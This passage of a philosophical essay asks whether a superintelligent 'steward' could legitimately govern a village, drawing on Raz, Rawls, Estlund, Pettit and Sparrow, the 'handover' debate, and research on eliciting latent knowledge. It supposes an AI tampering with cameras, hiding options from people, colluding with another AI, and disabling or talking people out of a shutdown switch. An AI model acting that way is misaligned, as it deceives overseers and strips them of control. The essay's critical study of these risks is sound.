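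Trustees generally don't have to give reasons for discretionary decisions, so the law already lets people hold a trustee to account without following her thinking. They can see what she sold, what she spent and what she paid herself. The steward could likewise list every house it demolished, every family that left, every change it made to Agnes's body and everything it acquired for its own use. This list would work well for exposing a steward that was enriching itself, as long as someone could confirm that it was complete. It would help much less if the steward sincerely but wrongly believed the village was thriving.

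### Getting an AI to report what it knows

So far, we have assumed that the steward is honest. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), is an early account of how hard it might be to build an honest one. It describes an AI that predicts what cameras will show, and a planner that picks actions whose predicted results look good to us. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that they showed happy people whatever was really happening. The AI's predictions would take this into account, but we couldn't see it on the screen. The problem is how to train the AI to tell us about the tampering.

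The obvious method is to ask the AI questions and reward correct answers. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), in its summary of the 2021 report, describes two systems this could produce. A "direct translator" reports what the AI's own model represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence available. The two give the same answer whenever people judge correctly. But if we train the AI on 1,000 questions and get 10 of the answers wrong ourselves, the simulator matches all 1,000 of our answers and the translator only 990, so training would favour the simulator.

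Researchers have since made progress on easier versions of the problem. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), they drew hidden facts out of simple test models that had been trained to conceal them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method for training models without human answers, which can work better than training on weak human answers when models outperform people at the task. But the method did no better than chance at picking out the poems preferred by someone who likes poems that mention the sun, because the model had no information about that preference. A steward could fail Agnes in the same way if what she cared about in the village was peculiar to her.

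Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of such methods under more realistic conditions and found none reliable. One test mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions, on which the researchers wanted the methods to express uncertainty. The methods were often at least as confident about the opinions as about the maths, and one marked every liberal answer correct. This is a bad sign for using them on questions about what is good for someone. The researchers also warn that where nobody has the right answers, a method's failure may go unnoticed until it does serious damage.

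Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, estimates a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing safety methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. In *Returning to ARC*, he explains that people may become unable to recognise malicious behaviour even when another AI points it out, or to tell real warnings from false alarms. ARC now hopes to explain how a neural network produces its behaviour and use the explanations to predict when it will go wrong. According to 4o4 AI's *Competing with sampling*, these explanations may be as incomprehensible to people as the network, because they are meant for an algorithm to use. This resembles the approach that worked for the Riemann proof, but Christiano gives ARC only about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

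An AI that reliably reported what it knew could tell Agnes whether her neighbours in the village would come if she fell, or whether someone had staged what she saw, but it still couldn't describe the nameless good to her.

### Being served and being able to know it

The Riemann hypothesis may be true even though nobody has proved it. Similarly, the nameless good might benefit Agnes even if nobody could ever confirm it, so our inability to check doesn't show that the steward is failing her. Some accounts connect whether she benefits with whether anyone can confirm it, for instance by making her awareness of getting what she wants part of the benefit. Even then, other people's inability to verify a benefit doesn't make it any smaller.

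Being able to check matters mainly for deciding what to accept. Suppose Agnes is considering a forty-year arrangement. She gains 10 units of well-being a year if the steward is right about it and loses 10 a year if the steward is wrong. If she could notice a failure, she would end the arrangement after one year. The table gives the average result.

| Chance that the steward is right | She would notice a failure | Nobody would notice |
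|---|---|---|
| 95% | +379.5 | +360 |
| 50% | +195 | 0 |
| 30% | +113 | −160 |

If the steward is right 95 per cent of the time, she loses little by being unable to notice its failures, and a ban on everything people can't follow would deprive her of a great deal. If it is right only 30 per cent of the time, whether she can notice its failures determines whether the arrangement is good or terrible. But people learn how reliable a helper is mostly by noticing when it fails. So she has the least idea how reliable the steward is with something like the nameless good, where checking would matter most if the steward were unreliable.

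This suggests limiting the steward to actions whose failure people would notice in time to undo, even if they can't follow its methods. Whether a government may act on reasons its citizens can't follow is a separate question. For Agnes, the rule would allow the injections if doctors could stop them at the first sign of harm. It would allow changes to the village in steps small enough to reverse, with the school left standing until she had seen how the first changes turned out. It would exclude the nameless good, so she would miss something wonderful if the steward is right about it.

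## Legitimate authority and reasons the governed cannot follow

Agnes can refuse an injection without affecting her neighbours, but the whole valley lives behind the same flood barrier. If every villager had to agree to it, one farmer could leave the rest unprotected. Decisions like this need somebody with legitimacy, which is the right to rule or decide for others, whether or not they do it well. Suppose the steward now gives the orders that a valley council used to give, and nobody can follow its reasons.

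### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz's theory of authority is the most favourable to the steward. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. People already have reasons to act in certain ways, such as to stay alive and to avoid poisoning their neighbours. An authority is normally justified if people act on those reasons better by obeying it than by using their own judgement. Raz called this the service conception of authority. He added that an order should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons, not just count as one more reason to weigh.

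Suppose the steward announces each morning whether the well water is safe. Over 100 mornings, Agnes would be right 70 times going by taste and smell, and 95 times if she always obeyed the steward. But suppose she treats the announcements as advice and ignores them on the 20 mornings when she feels sure they are wrong. If the steward was right on 18 of those mornings, she gains 2 correct decisions and loses 18, which leaves her with 79. She does best by always obeying the steward, although she knows it is sometimes wrong.

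All of this holds even if she doesn't know how the steward tests the water, so opaque reasoning is not an obstacle in itself. Raz also thought that authority varies from person to person and from subject to subject. A hydrologist who is right 97 times on her own has no such reason to obey the steward about water, though she may have one to obey it about medicines. This limits the authority of human governments, because some citizens always know more than the government about something. A steward that was better than everyone at nearly everything would have authority over everyone on nearly every subject, unless something other than success rates limited it.

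### Matters that people should decide for themselves

Raz did set another limit. On some matters it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well, and an authority's better judgement gives it no right to decide those. For example, even if the steward's matches lasted 90 per cent of the time and the villagers' own choices only 60 per cent, it still couldn't order anyone to marry. People don't object in the same way to letting someone else determine whether the well contains bacteria.

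This limit is harder to apply to the school, because no villager ever decided by herself whether to keep it open. If 301 people vote, Agnes's vote changes the result only when the other 300 split evenly, and whenever she is outvoted she lives with other people's decision. The steward could therefore say that she loses almost nothing if it decides instead.

But she does lose her part in a decision that the villagers made together, at meetings where they could change each other's minds. If deciding together is valuable in much the same way as deciding for oneself, the villagers should keep the decisions about what kind of place they live in, even if they make them worse than the steward would. This seems reasonable, but it extends Raz's point about individuals to groups and needs its own defence.

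Technical decisions often involve choices of this kind. A higher barrier might save two more houses in a bad flood but turn the meadow into a marsh. The steward can calculate both effects far better than the villagers, but it can still let them choose how much meadow to give up.

### Knowing that the steward does better

In a 2006 essay, *The Problem of Authority*, Raz added that people must be able to know who has authority over them. An authority is useful because it helps people act on their reasons, and it can't do that reliably if they have no trustworthy way to tell that it deserves obedience. So on his view, a steward would lack authority if nobody could establish that it was superior, even if it was.

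People can establish that the steward meets Raz's standard by looking at its record, without following its reasoning. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, doubts that they could still do this if the gap in ability became very large. In the well case they clearly could, because they can compare the announcements with who fell ill. In the village case, the record depends on who keeps it. Suppose the steward has made ten large changes and counts nine successes, while the villagers count three. Raz's standard depends on the reasons people really have, not their opinions about those reasons, so the steward could be right about all nine, but the villagers have no good way to find out.

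The steward's good record on water is hardly evidence that the steward and the villagers mean the same thing by a good village, and the steward has no record at all on the nameless good. Raz's theory can therefore give the steward wide authority when people can't understand its means but can recognise the outcome, and very little when they can't recognise the outcome.

### Reasons that citizens can accept

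In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls held that governments use power properly only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens, as free and equal people, can reasonably be expected to endorse. He thought good results alone did not justify political power. On these essentials, officials should rely on common sense, widely accepted beliefs and uncontroversial science. Rawls excluded even elaborate economic theories if experts disputed them, so he would hardly have accepted an argument that no human can follow.

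His requirement applies only to the constitution and basic justice. Citizens who have never studied economics can understand why they might want a central bank to set interest rates. The villagers could similarly agree, for reasons they all understand, that the steward should decide when to close the flood gates. But the steward couldn't take away their votes or redistribute their land based on an argument they can't assess.

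The steward might try to get round this by finding a separate reason for each person. It could tell a farmer that moving the market will protect his fields, and tell the vicar that it will reduce drinking, while acting on a reason neither could follow. Both statements might be true, but Rawls also expected officials to believe sincerely that the reasons they offer are enough to justify what they do. If the steward believed that about the reasons it gave the farmer and the vicar, it wouldn't need the other one.

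### Being right and being in charge

A mechanic may know that a van needs new brakes, but he can't order its owner to buy them. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund answers anyone who claims power because of superior knowledge with the question, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He accepts that some people know better than others what a society should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. Authority over people, he argues, has to be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who knows better.

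A superintelligence would weaken that last reason. Nobody reasonable disputes that computers play better chess than we do, and the same may soon be true of flood engineering. But people could still reasonably dispute whether the steward knows best how a village should live, because they have no agreed way to judge that. Others, including the philosopher Daniel Viehoff, whose argument Rost cites, reject rule by experts for reasons that don't depend on doubt about who the experts are, so their objection would stand even if nobody could reasonably dispute the steward's wisdom.

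Estlund thinks someone can have authority over people who never agreed to it. In his example, a flight attendant takes charge after a plane crash and tells an unhurt passenger to help the injured. The passenger has a duty to obey even without accepting her authority, because refusing to accept it would be wrong. A steward could have similar authority during an epidemic if it alone knew how to stop the disease. But the flight attendant's authority ends when the ambulances arrive, so the example doesn't support a permanent ruler.

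### Who needs an explanation

Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people who live under institutions they can't easily leave need to be able to speak up for their own interests. Suppose the steward allocates houses and gives Agnes a damp one. She needs to know the rule, such as priority for families with small children, and how the steward applied it to her. Then she can plan around the rule, object to it, or point out that her grandson has moved in. She doesn't need to understand the steward's software, but she can do none of these things if nobody can state the rule in words she understands.

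In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar argues that the reasonably competent members of the whole political community must be able to determine whether those who hold power use it legitimately and with proper authority. An auditor or a journalist could do much of this on Agnes's behalf, so she needn't follow it all herself. The table compares these requirements and also includes the philosopher Thomas Christiano's view, as Rost describes it.

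| Account | Who has to understand | What they have to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Raz | The people under the authority | How well it does, but not its reasoning |
| Rawls | Every reasonable citizen | The case for the basic rules |
| Estlund | Every reasonable citizen | The case for who is in charge |
| Thomas Christiano | Every citizen | That institutions treat her as an equal |
| Vredenburgh | Each person a decision affects | The rule and how it applied to her |
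| Lazar | Reasonably competent citizens, on behalf of the rest | That those in power are using it properly |

Nobody in the table requires citizens to understand every step of every decision. A steward could meet all six requirements while using engineering that no human could follow, as long as people understood the rules it worked under and could see how well it performed. It would fail most of them if no one could understand the rules or what counted as success.

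That could happen without anybody putting an AI in charge. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Even if humans still held every public office, Lazar's requirement would not be met if no competent citizen could tell what the officials were doing or why.

### Two attempts to apply these theories to AI

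Rost proposes six tests for any plan to let an AI govern: legitimacy, accountability, whether people can correct it or shut it down, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience under stress. Rost applies them to existing unelected bodies, then to a superintelligence with a limited role in government, which fails four of them for structural reasons. Better institutions could probably fix the failures on scope and resilience. Rost thinks the other two, which concern domination and giving public reasons for incomprehensible decisions, need new political theory.

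Rost's most useful observation is that the checks on a very capable ruler tend to fail together. A court, an auditor and a newspaper are separate checks if each can read the valley's accounts, but if nobody can read them and all three depend on the steward's summary, none of them will catch a mistake in it.

Rost traces the failures to a hidden assumption that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Most of the theories need less than that. A child can't think like a surgeon but can tell whether her leg still hurts, and Raz relies on that sort of evidence. Rost also makes every test a necessary condition, while admitting that existing institutions don't pass all six perfectly. Taken literally, this would count against central banks too. The tests are more helpful when applied to one kind of decision at a time, since the steward might pass them for decisions about flood gates but not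 for decisions about the school's future.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether ethics experts or the people an AI will affect should decide which values go into it. Reasonable people disagree about ethics, so nobody can simply show that one set of values is correct. Steingrüber and Baum call this a justificatory gap, which supporters of democracy hope to fill by giving everyone a say. Steingrüber and Baum think certainty would close the gap, because we could justify imposing what we knew was right.

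This last step is doubtful, and it matters a great deal for handover. If it were right, a steward that could prove what makes a village good would not need votes. But certainty wouldn't have given Agnes's sister the right to redirect her cheque, so Estlund's question still needs an answer even when there is no uncertainty.

Steingrüber and Baum also consider whether voting might produce better decisions. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, large groups can be much more reliable than their members. If 101 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. But if each has only a 50 per cent chance, the majority also has a 50 per cent chance, however many people vote. The villagers are in this position when they judge the nameless good. If the strangeness of the new village misled them,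 so that each had a 40 per cent chance of judging it correctly, the majority would be right only about 2 per cent of the time.

The case for a vote on the village therefore can't depend on the crowd's accuracy. Steingrüber and Baum find the argument that democracy prevents illegitimate coercion more promising, but they think its supporters still have to show that an AI's values can coerce its users and that a vote would make this coercion legitimate. They favour a mixture of expert judgement and public input, with safeguards against anyone monopolising AI.

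### The handover argument

In October 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander published *Against Against Handover*, which brought these questions into public debate about real plans. He treats the state as a provider of services that people might reasonably automate, as they automate others. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Alexander distinguishes handover from successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at our expense. In a handover, people still put their own interests first but conclude that AI in positions of control would serve those interests best.

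Alexander describes five versions, called Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. He seems to prefer the last, in which people satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit". This is close to Raz's service conception without its limits, because an AI may rule people if it serves their interests better than they would, and they need not keep any decisions for themselves. Alexander does require people to be satisfied that the AI is aligned first, but Teslo finds it unclear how they ever could be. This requirement is also Raz's condition about knowledge, which is very hard to meet when the instruction is so broad.

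Teslo's main objection, which is closer to Rawls, is that in a world like Alexander's it is hard to see what democracy would mean or when most of humanity would have consented. Teslo describes someone at a large AI company who didn't want a handover but saw no other option once superintelligence existed. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community outside the companies accepts some version of handover, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. This is one writer's impression after three weeks in San Francisco, so it may be quite inaccurate.

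Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, also noticed this resignation. In a lecture at Harvard, he said that people in the industry share a "silent consensus" because they think handover is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). He published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), as his own view, not the company's. He rejects giving up "human primacy", which is like extending Raz's limit from individuals to humanity as a whole. He also points out that AI has put fewer people out of work than believers in the consensus would have expected. This is evidence about how fast people are losing control, not about whether AI would have a right to rule. He concedes that if companies run by AI outcompete human ones, many basic principles of liberalism may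 have to go.

In the Axios report on views inside Anthropic, Mills describes supporters' argument that once statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. This is Raz's comparison of success rates, and it works well for cars because everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better and anyone can count them. It is harder to apply to government, where people disagree about what to count.

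Mills also reports that Dario Amodei wants to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, but expects many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. These remarks are much closer to Raz's full view than Alexander's proposal is. In 2024, Amodei suggested a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. This case is harder because who gets what is a matter of basic justice. Rawls would therefore want every citizen to be able to assess the principle, even if it was "derived from human values", as Amodei thought it could be.

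According to Castro, Amodei replied that AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that society should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He compared the case for handover to old arguments for autocracy, which fail even if autocrats decide faster. This is essentially Estlund's position. Amodei also complained that Axios had confused letting AI govern with letting it finish a task, such as designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

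The distinction holds as long as people set the tasks, judge the results and can take the tasks back. It becomes less clear as the tasks multiply. If the steward runs the flood gates, the clinic and the school budget from start to finish, every decision the council still makes may depend on a choice the steward has already made.

Not everyone accepts the denial. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the denial consistent with everything else Amodei has said in public. This disagreement is partly about how to interpret Amodei, and the argument over legitimacy doesn't depend on it.

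### What the public wants

The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 American adults about the futures that AI companies describe as successes. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports that 68 per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67 per cent viewed a future run by AI negatively, and 59 per cent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Answers to such questions can depend on the wording, and Teslo is a critic of handover.

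Polls about AI in general had similar results. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, reports five national polls from 2026 in which between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys because he distrusted any single one, and every survey he found had more negative than positive answers. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37 per cent chose it, while 52 per cent were more concerned than excited and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned.

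The polls show that a handover now would lack the actual consent of most Americans, and they don't cover other countries. They don't settle whether a handover could be legitimate. Rawls's test is what reasonable citizens could accept, which may differ from what a majority currently thinks. On Raz's theory, people can be wrong about who would serve them best. A later poll in favour of a handover wouldn't settle its legitimacy either, particularly if AI had persuaded people to change their minds.

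### If there is no stable alternative

Mowshowitz agrees that handover is a bad solution and that almost nobody wants it, but he thinks the alternatives its critics suggest are either worse or so unstable that they would soon collapse. For example, the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to stay in control by monitoring AI closely and using aligned systems to keep ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz replies that this would require a cap on the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce one.

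This is an argument from necessity, and none of the theories of authority above would make a ruler legitimate just because people couldn't avoid having one. Estlund's flight attendant comes closest, since the passengers have no better option than to follow her, but she didn't cause the crash. A company that built a superintelligence knowing nobody could govern it could hardly use the resulting emergency to justify letting it rule.

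Mowshowitz does name one alternative he thinks is no worse than handover, which is not to build superintelligent AI at all. Many people support this option. In the Blue Rose poll, 58 per cent said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing, and 45 per cent wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist.

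## Benevolent power that no one can resist

Even a steward with every right to run the flood gates could leave Agnes unfree. In *Domination and Subordination*, the political philosopher Philip Pettit (2026) defends the view that a person's freedom depends on what others are able to do to her, not just on what they do. He calls this view republican because he traces it to ancient Rome. In an interview with Persuasion, he says the Romans thought having a master made someone unfree, and illustrated this with the example of a slave whose master is kind.

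### The kind master

Suppose a master never gives his slave an order. The slave works when he likes and goes where he likes. If freedom only means that nobody interferes, he is free, which seems absurd. He does everything with his master's permission, and the master could withdraw it at any time.

On Pettit's account, someone interferes with a choice by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. A person is dominated when someone else has the power to interfere in these ways more or less at will, whether or not they ever do. For example, an employer who could fire a woman for her political opinions dominates her even if he lets her say what she likes at election time, because she can speak only as long as he allows it.

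People can also interfere with someone without dominating them. *Digital Domination* (2025) gives the example of a Metro passenger who unknowingly takes a woman's favourite seat. He upsets her plans but has no general power over her.

Pettit is mainly concerned with basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house and managing one's own affairs. He thinks people are secure enough in these if they can look each other in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to anyone's power to interfere. He calls this the eyeball test. The test depends on whether people have such a reason, not on how they feel, because a timid person may cringe before someone harmless, and a person can be dominated without knowing it. Agnes could fail the test even if she chatted cheerfully with the steward every morning.

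Those who define freedom as non-interference, such as the philosopher Ian Carter, can answer that the kind master worries us only because he might turn cruel. If the chance of that is 1 in 100 this year, and the chance that the steward will turn on Agnes is 1 in a million, the steward is ten thousand times less of a threat. Pettit agrees that the probability matters, but he thinks being in someone's power is a separate ground for complaint, however small the probability. The two views differ more clearly about the steward than about any human master, because no human master has ever been as reliable.

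The philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that Pettit's view makes domination inescapable, because other people could always band together against someone. Long before Agnes had a steward, for example, twenty neighbours could have got together and burned down her house, which would seem to put her in their power. Pettit replies that an agent that can interfere is different from a group of people who might form one. The neighbours would first have to find out that they could rely on each other, whereas the steward can act alone.

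### Sparrow's argument about friendly AI

In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said of a future in which computers had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's work to explain why this would be bad even if the computers were devoted owners. A dog may have the run of the house, but only as long as its owner permits it. His argument goes roughly like this:

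1. We are free only if nothing dominates us.
2. A superintelligence would be able to interfere in our choices.
3. We couldn't check or remove it, because it could outwit any attempt.
4. So it would dominate us, however friendly it was, and we would be unfree.
5. Our freedom gives us strong reason not to create something that would dominate us.
6. So if research on AI might really lead to superintelligence, we have strong reason to stop it.

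Sparrow takes the third premise from writers who worry about superintelligence. His conclusion wouldn't follow if people could keep a very capable AI under control, so he objects to uncontrollable power rather than ability itself.

One reply is that a friendly AI would interfere only when doing so served our interests. Sparrow answers that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that power used for our good is compatible with our freedom only if we could resist it.

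A friendly AI might instead ask us what we want, listen to our discussions and then carry out our decisions. Sparrow sees some merit in this, since people can clearly use AI to pursue their own goals. But he thinks power must be "hostage to reason". A government has to justify what it does in terms its citizens accept, and if it fails to convince them, they must be able to check it, ultimately by overthrowing it. A superintelligence that consulted us would do so only as long as it chose to.

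The same difficulty affects corrigibility, AI researchers' term for a system's willingness to accept correction and shutdown even when it has an incentive to resist. Rost points out that a corrigible superintelligence would accept constraints it could overcome. Even if a master always does what his slave asks, the slave still depends on the master continuing to do so.

Sparrow thinks that even if designers could build an AI that would never want to harm us, we wouldn't be free if it could still harm us should it want to. We would be free only if it *couldn't* act against our interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit, and wonders whether something with such fixed desires would be a genuine agent. The second doubt is weak because, as Luck (2024) points out in *Freedom, AI and God*, most of us are incapable of wanting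 to torture a child for fun, yet we are still agents.

Sparrow also warns that fixed motives could tie an AI to a mistaken idea of our interests, which is a more serious problem. Even if a steward were unable to want to hurt Agnes, its fixed idea of what makes a village thrive might lead it to take her village away from her.

### If the argument also counts against God

Luck, also a philosopher, doubts Sparrow's argument because a very similar one would show that we shouldn't want a good God to exist:

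1. We should want to be free.
2. If we should want to be free, we should want nothing to dominate us.
3. A perfectly good God would dominate us, because God could interfere in our choices and we couldn't control or resist it.
4. So we should not want such a God to exist.

Luck doesn't assume that God exists. Many people would welcome a perfectly good God, including some who don't believe in one, and they have to reject one of the premises. All of Sparrow's reasons for thinking that a friendly AI would dominate us seem to apply to God too. God's goodness wouldn't give us control, we could never remove God from power, and we could hardly look God in the eye as equals. In the Book of Job, Job similarly complains that no umpire stands between him and God.

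God's goodness may be more secure than an AI's. On the account Luck borrows from the philosopher Richard Swinburne, God knows which action is best and always does it, because no irrational desires get in the way. An AI's friendliness would depend on how people had built it, and they might have made mistakes. This makes God much safer than an AI, but it doesn't give us any more control. Even a perfectly good God might act against one person's interests for the sake of others.

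People would also have to establish that an AI was friendly, whereas a good God is good by definition. Koutsakis and Giannakaki reply to Luck in *There is no "AI" in "Freedom" or in "God"* (2024) that relying on an AI to dominate us rightly is highly problematic if we grasp how it works, and even more so if, like Agnes, we don't. But this is a reason to doubt that we could identify a good master, whereas Sparrow claimed that even a good one would make us unfree.

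The most important difference seems to be that people would create the AI. Brecka (2025), in *Creatures and creators*, considers how the prospect of creating such machines affects debates about God's status as creator. Believers often hold that God has authority over people because God made them, but the AI couldn't claim that authority over the people who made it. Nobody decides whether God exists, so hoping for a good God imposes nothing on anyone, while a company that builds a superintelligence puts everyone else in its power. Someone can therefore consistently welcome a good God and oppose building a friendly superintelligence. That supports Sparrow's conclusion about research, though not his suggestion that benevolent domination is always unwelcome.

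### Whether the lost freedom would be bad

Luck himself rejects the premise that we should want to be free without qualification. He imagines a future in which technology has made people decadent and fearful, and they decide to attack every alien civilisation that has a superintelligent AI or is close to building one. If their own AI can't act against their interests, they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. If it can, it stops them. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though its AI dominates humanity. He concludes that we should want to be "optimally free", meaning as free as we can be while leaving room for a dominator that would interfere only when doing so was right.

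He finds support in the philosopher Anca Gheaus's work on parents. She argues that removing parents' power to interfere arbitrarily in their children's lives would deprive children of care and intimacy that matter more. But she also thinks parents should raise children in the least dominating way they can.

Luck's story shows that freedom can matter less than preventing an atrocity, and an AI that people could have switched off would have been useless when it was needed. But the AI in the story protects the aliens from humans. Agnes threatens nobody by refusing the nameless good, so the story doesn't justify giving the steward power over that decision. Children are also a poor model for her, because they usually outgrow the need for protection. Luck also accepts that children's abilities make them vulnerable in ways that adults are not.

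The story also doesn't show that losing freedom is harmless. It would have been even better if the AI could have stopped the attack and then returned to human control. So people in Luck's second future seem to lose something valuable for a good reason. Sparrow could accept this, since he allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets. Luck isn't confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of dominator.

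### Objecting to what one cannot follow

Republicans accept some powers that can interfere with people. Pettit thinks the state can make laws without dominating anyone if citizens share control of it on roughly equal terms. They choose who holds office. They can also contest decisions in the courts, in the media or on the streets, but only if they have some idea of what was decided.

Agnes can complain that the injections make her dizzy. She can also complain about the village, though someone would then have to work out whether she or the steward is right. She can object to being given the nameless good when she can't understand it, but not to anything about the good itself.

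Agnes's lack of understanding can also hide interference from her. If the steward offers her only the two plans for the village that it prefers and leaves out a third, it has removed an option, and she would probably never find out. A slave usually knows what his master has forbidden, so Agnes could be worse off than a slave in this respect, though the steward treats her far better.

Pettit adds that people who lose a public decision should have good reason to think it was just "tough luck". For example, if the government builds a prison near someone's house, she should have reason to think it would have gone there even if no official had been hostile or indifferent to her. Agnes can reach this conclusion about a vote by counting hands, and she could reach it about a lottery for the last dry house in the valley by watching the draw. If the steward allocates the house for reasons nobody can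 follow, she can't tell bad luck from indifference. So the villagers have some reason to use simple procedures that everyone can watch, even if the steward's choices would be slightly better.

When officials dominate people, republicans usually recommend institutional changes, such as limiting the officials' powers or replacing the officials. As Rost argues, this remedy does not address domination that comes from the gap in ability itself.

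### Representatives and the power to stop

Agnes needn't contest every decision herself. On Pettit's account, any person or group can contest decisions in the people's name if others accept, under the constitution, that they may. Few people read planning law, for example, but a lawyer can read it for them. But if no human understands what the steward has done, only another AI could contest it for her.

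That could reduce domination if the second AI were independent and the steward couldn't act without its agreement. The two might collude one day, but by Pettit's distinction this possibility doesn't yet make them a single agent with power over Agnes. But she would still depend on the second AI's goodwill, as a slave might depend on a neighbour who restrains his master. To have any control, she and the other villagers would need to be able to dismiss their representative and choose another. They could judge it by how it had handled disputes they could follow, though this would be weaker evidence of how it had handled the ones they couldn't.

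Using a power to stop the steward would require much less understanding, just as a passenger can pull the emergency cord without knowing how to drive a train.

| | The cure | The village | The nameless good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agnes objects herself | She can say what has gone wrong | She can say what she has lost | She can object only to getting something she can't understand |
| Someone objects for her | A doctor can point to side effects | A neighbour or lawyer can argue from what people see | Only another AI could discuss its merits |
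| She or the villagers stop it | They can end the injections | They can halt changes, but may be unable to reverse them | She can refuse it, but may not want to give it up later, even if it is bad for her |

If the villagers can withdraw consent and stop the steward for any reason, including a bad one, the steward no longer acts entirely at its own will. People can't always tell when the steward has failed, so this right is a poor way to discover its mistakes, but it still gives them control over the steward.

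Rost warns that a formal right to override an AI is not enough if people lack the practical capacity to use it. The steward would have to be unable to disable the switch, and it shouldn't be able to talk the villagers out of using it whenever it wanted. The villagers would also have to be able to manage without the steward. If it runs the flood gates and the clinic, and people would die within days of stopping it, the villagers can't safely use the switch. They could keep the switch usable by having some people work the gates by hand every month, though this would take time and perhaps lead to a few mistakes.

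It also matters who holds the switch, because if Agnes could shut down the flood gates by herself, she would have a dominating power over her neighbours. The villagers should therefore share control over what affects them all, and each should have a veto over what happens to her own body and mind. In the case of the nameless good, a veto that the steward couldn't override would give Agnes nearly all the control that matters. The villagers would need more than the power to stop the steward, because they would also want to choose what it did next, which would require some understanding of the alternatives.

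### Better off and still unfree

Suppose Agnes has no such control, but the steward is right about everything. Her hands work, what she cared about in the village has survived, and the nameless good is wonderful for her. A republican, whose complaint is about her status and not her welfare, can accept all of this and still call her unfree because she lives as she does only with the steward's permission.

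Kolodny also cares about status, but he thinks the real wrong is being another person's inferior. As Pettit describes this view, only natural persons can be superior or inferior to one another, so the steward couldn't be Agnes's superior, although the people who controlled it might be. Kolodny also thinks a powerful person stops being someone's superior if he neither uses nor endorses his greater power. Pettit grants that this would end the inferiority on Kolodny's view, but he points out that it wouldn't end the domination, because a husband who regrets the power the law gives him over his wife still has it.

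If Pettit is right, the steward can't answer the complaint by doing more for Agnes, just as the employer couldn't answer it by raising the woman's wages. The benefits might still outweigh the complaint. Agnes might reasonably agree to depend on a steward that nobody could stop if that were the only way to regain the use of her hands, and she would then be healthier but less free.
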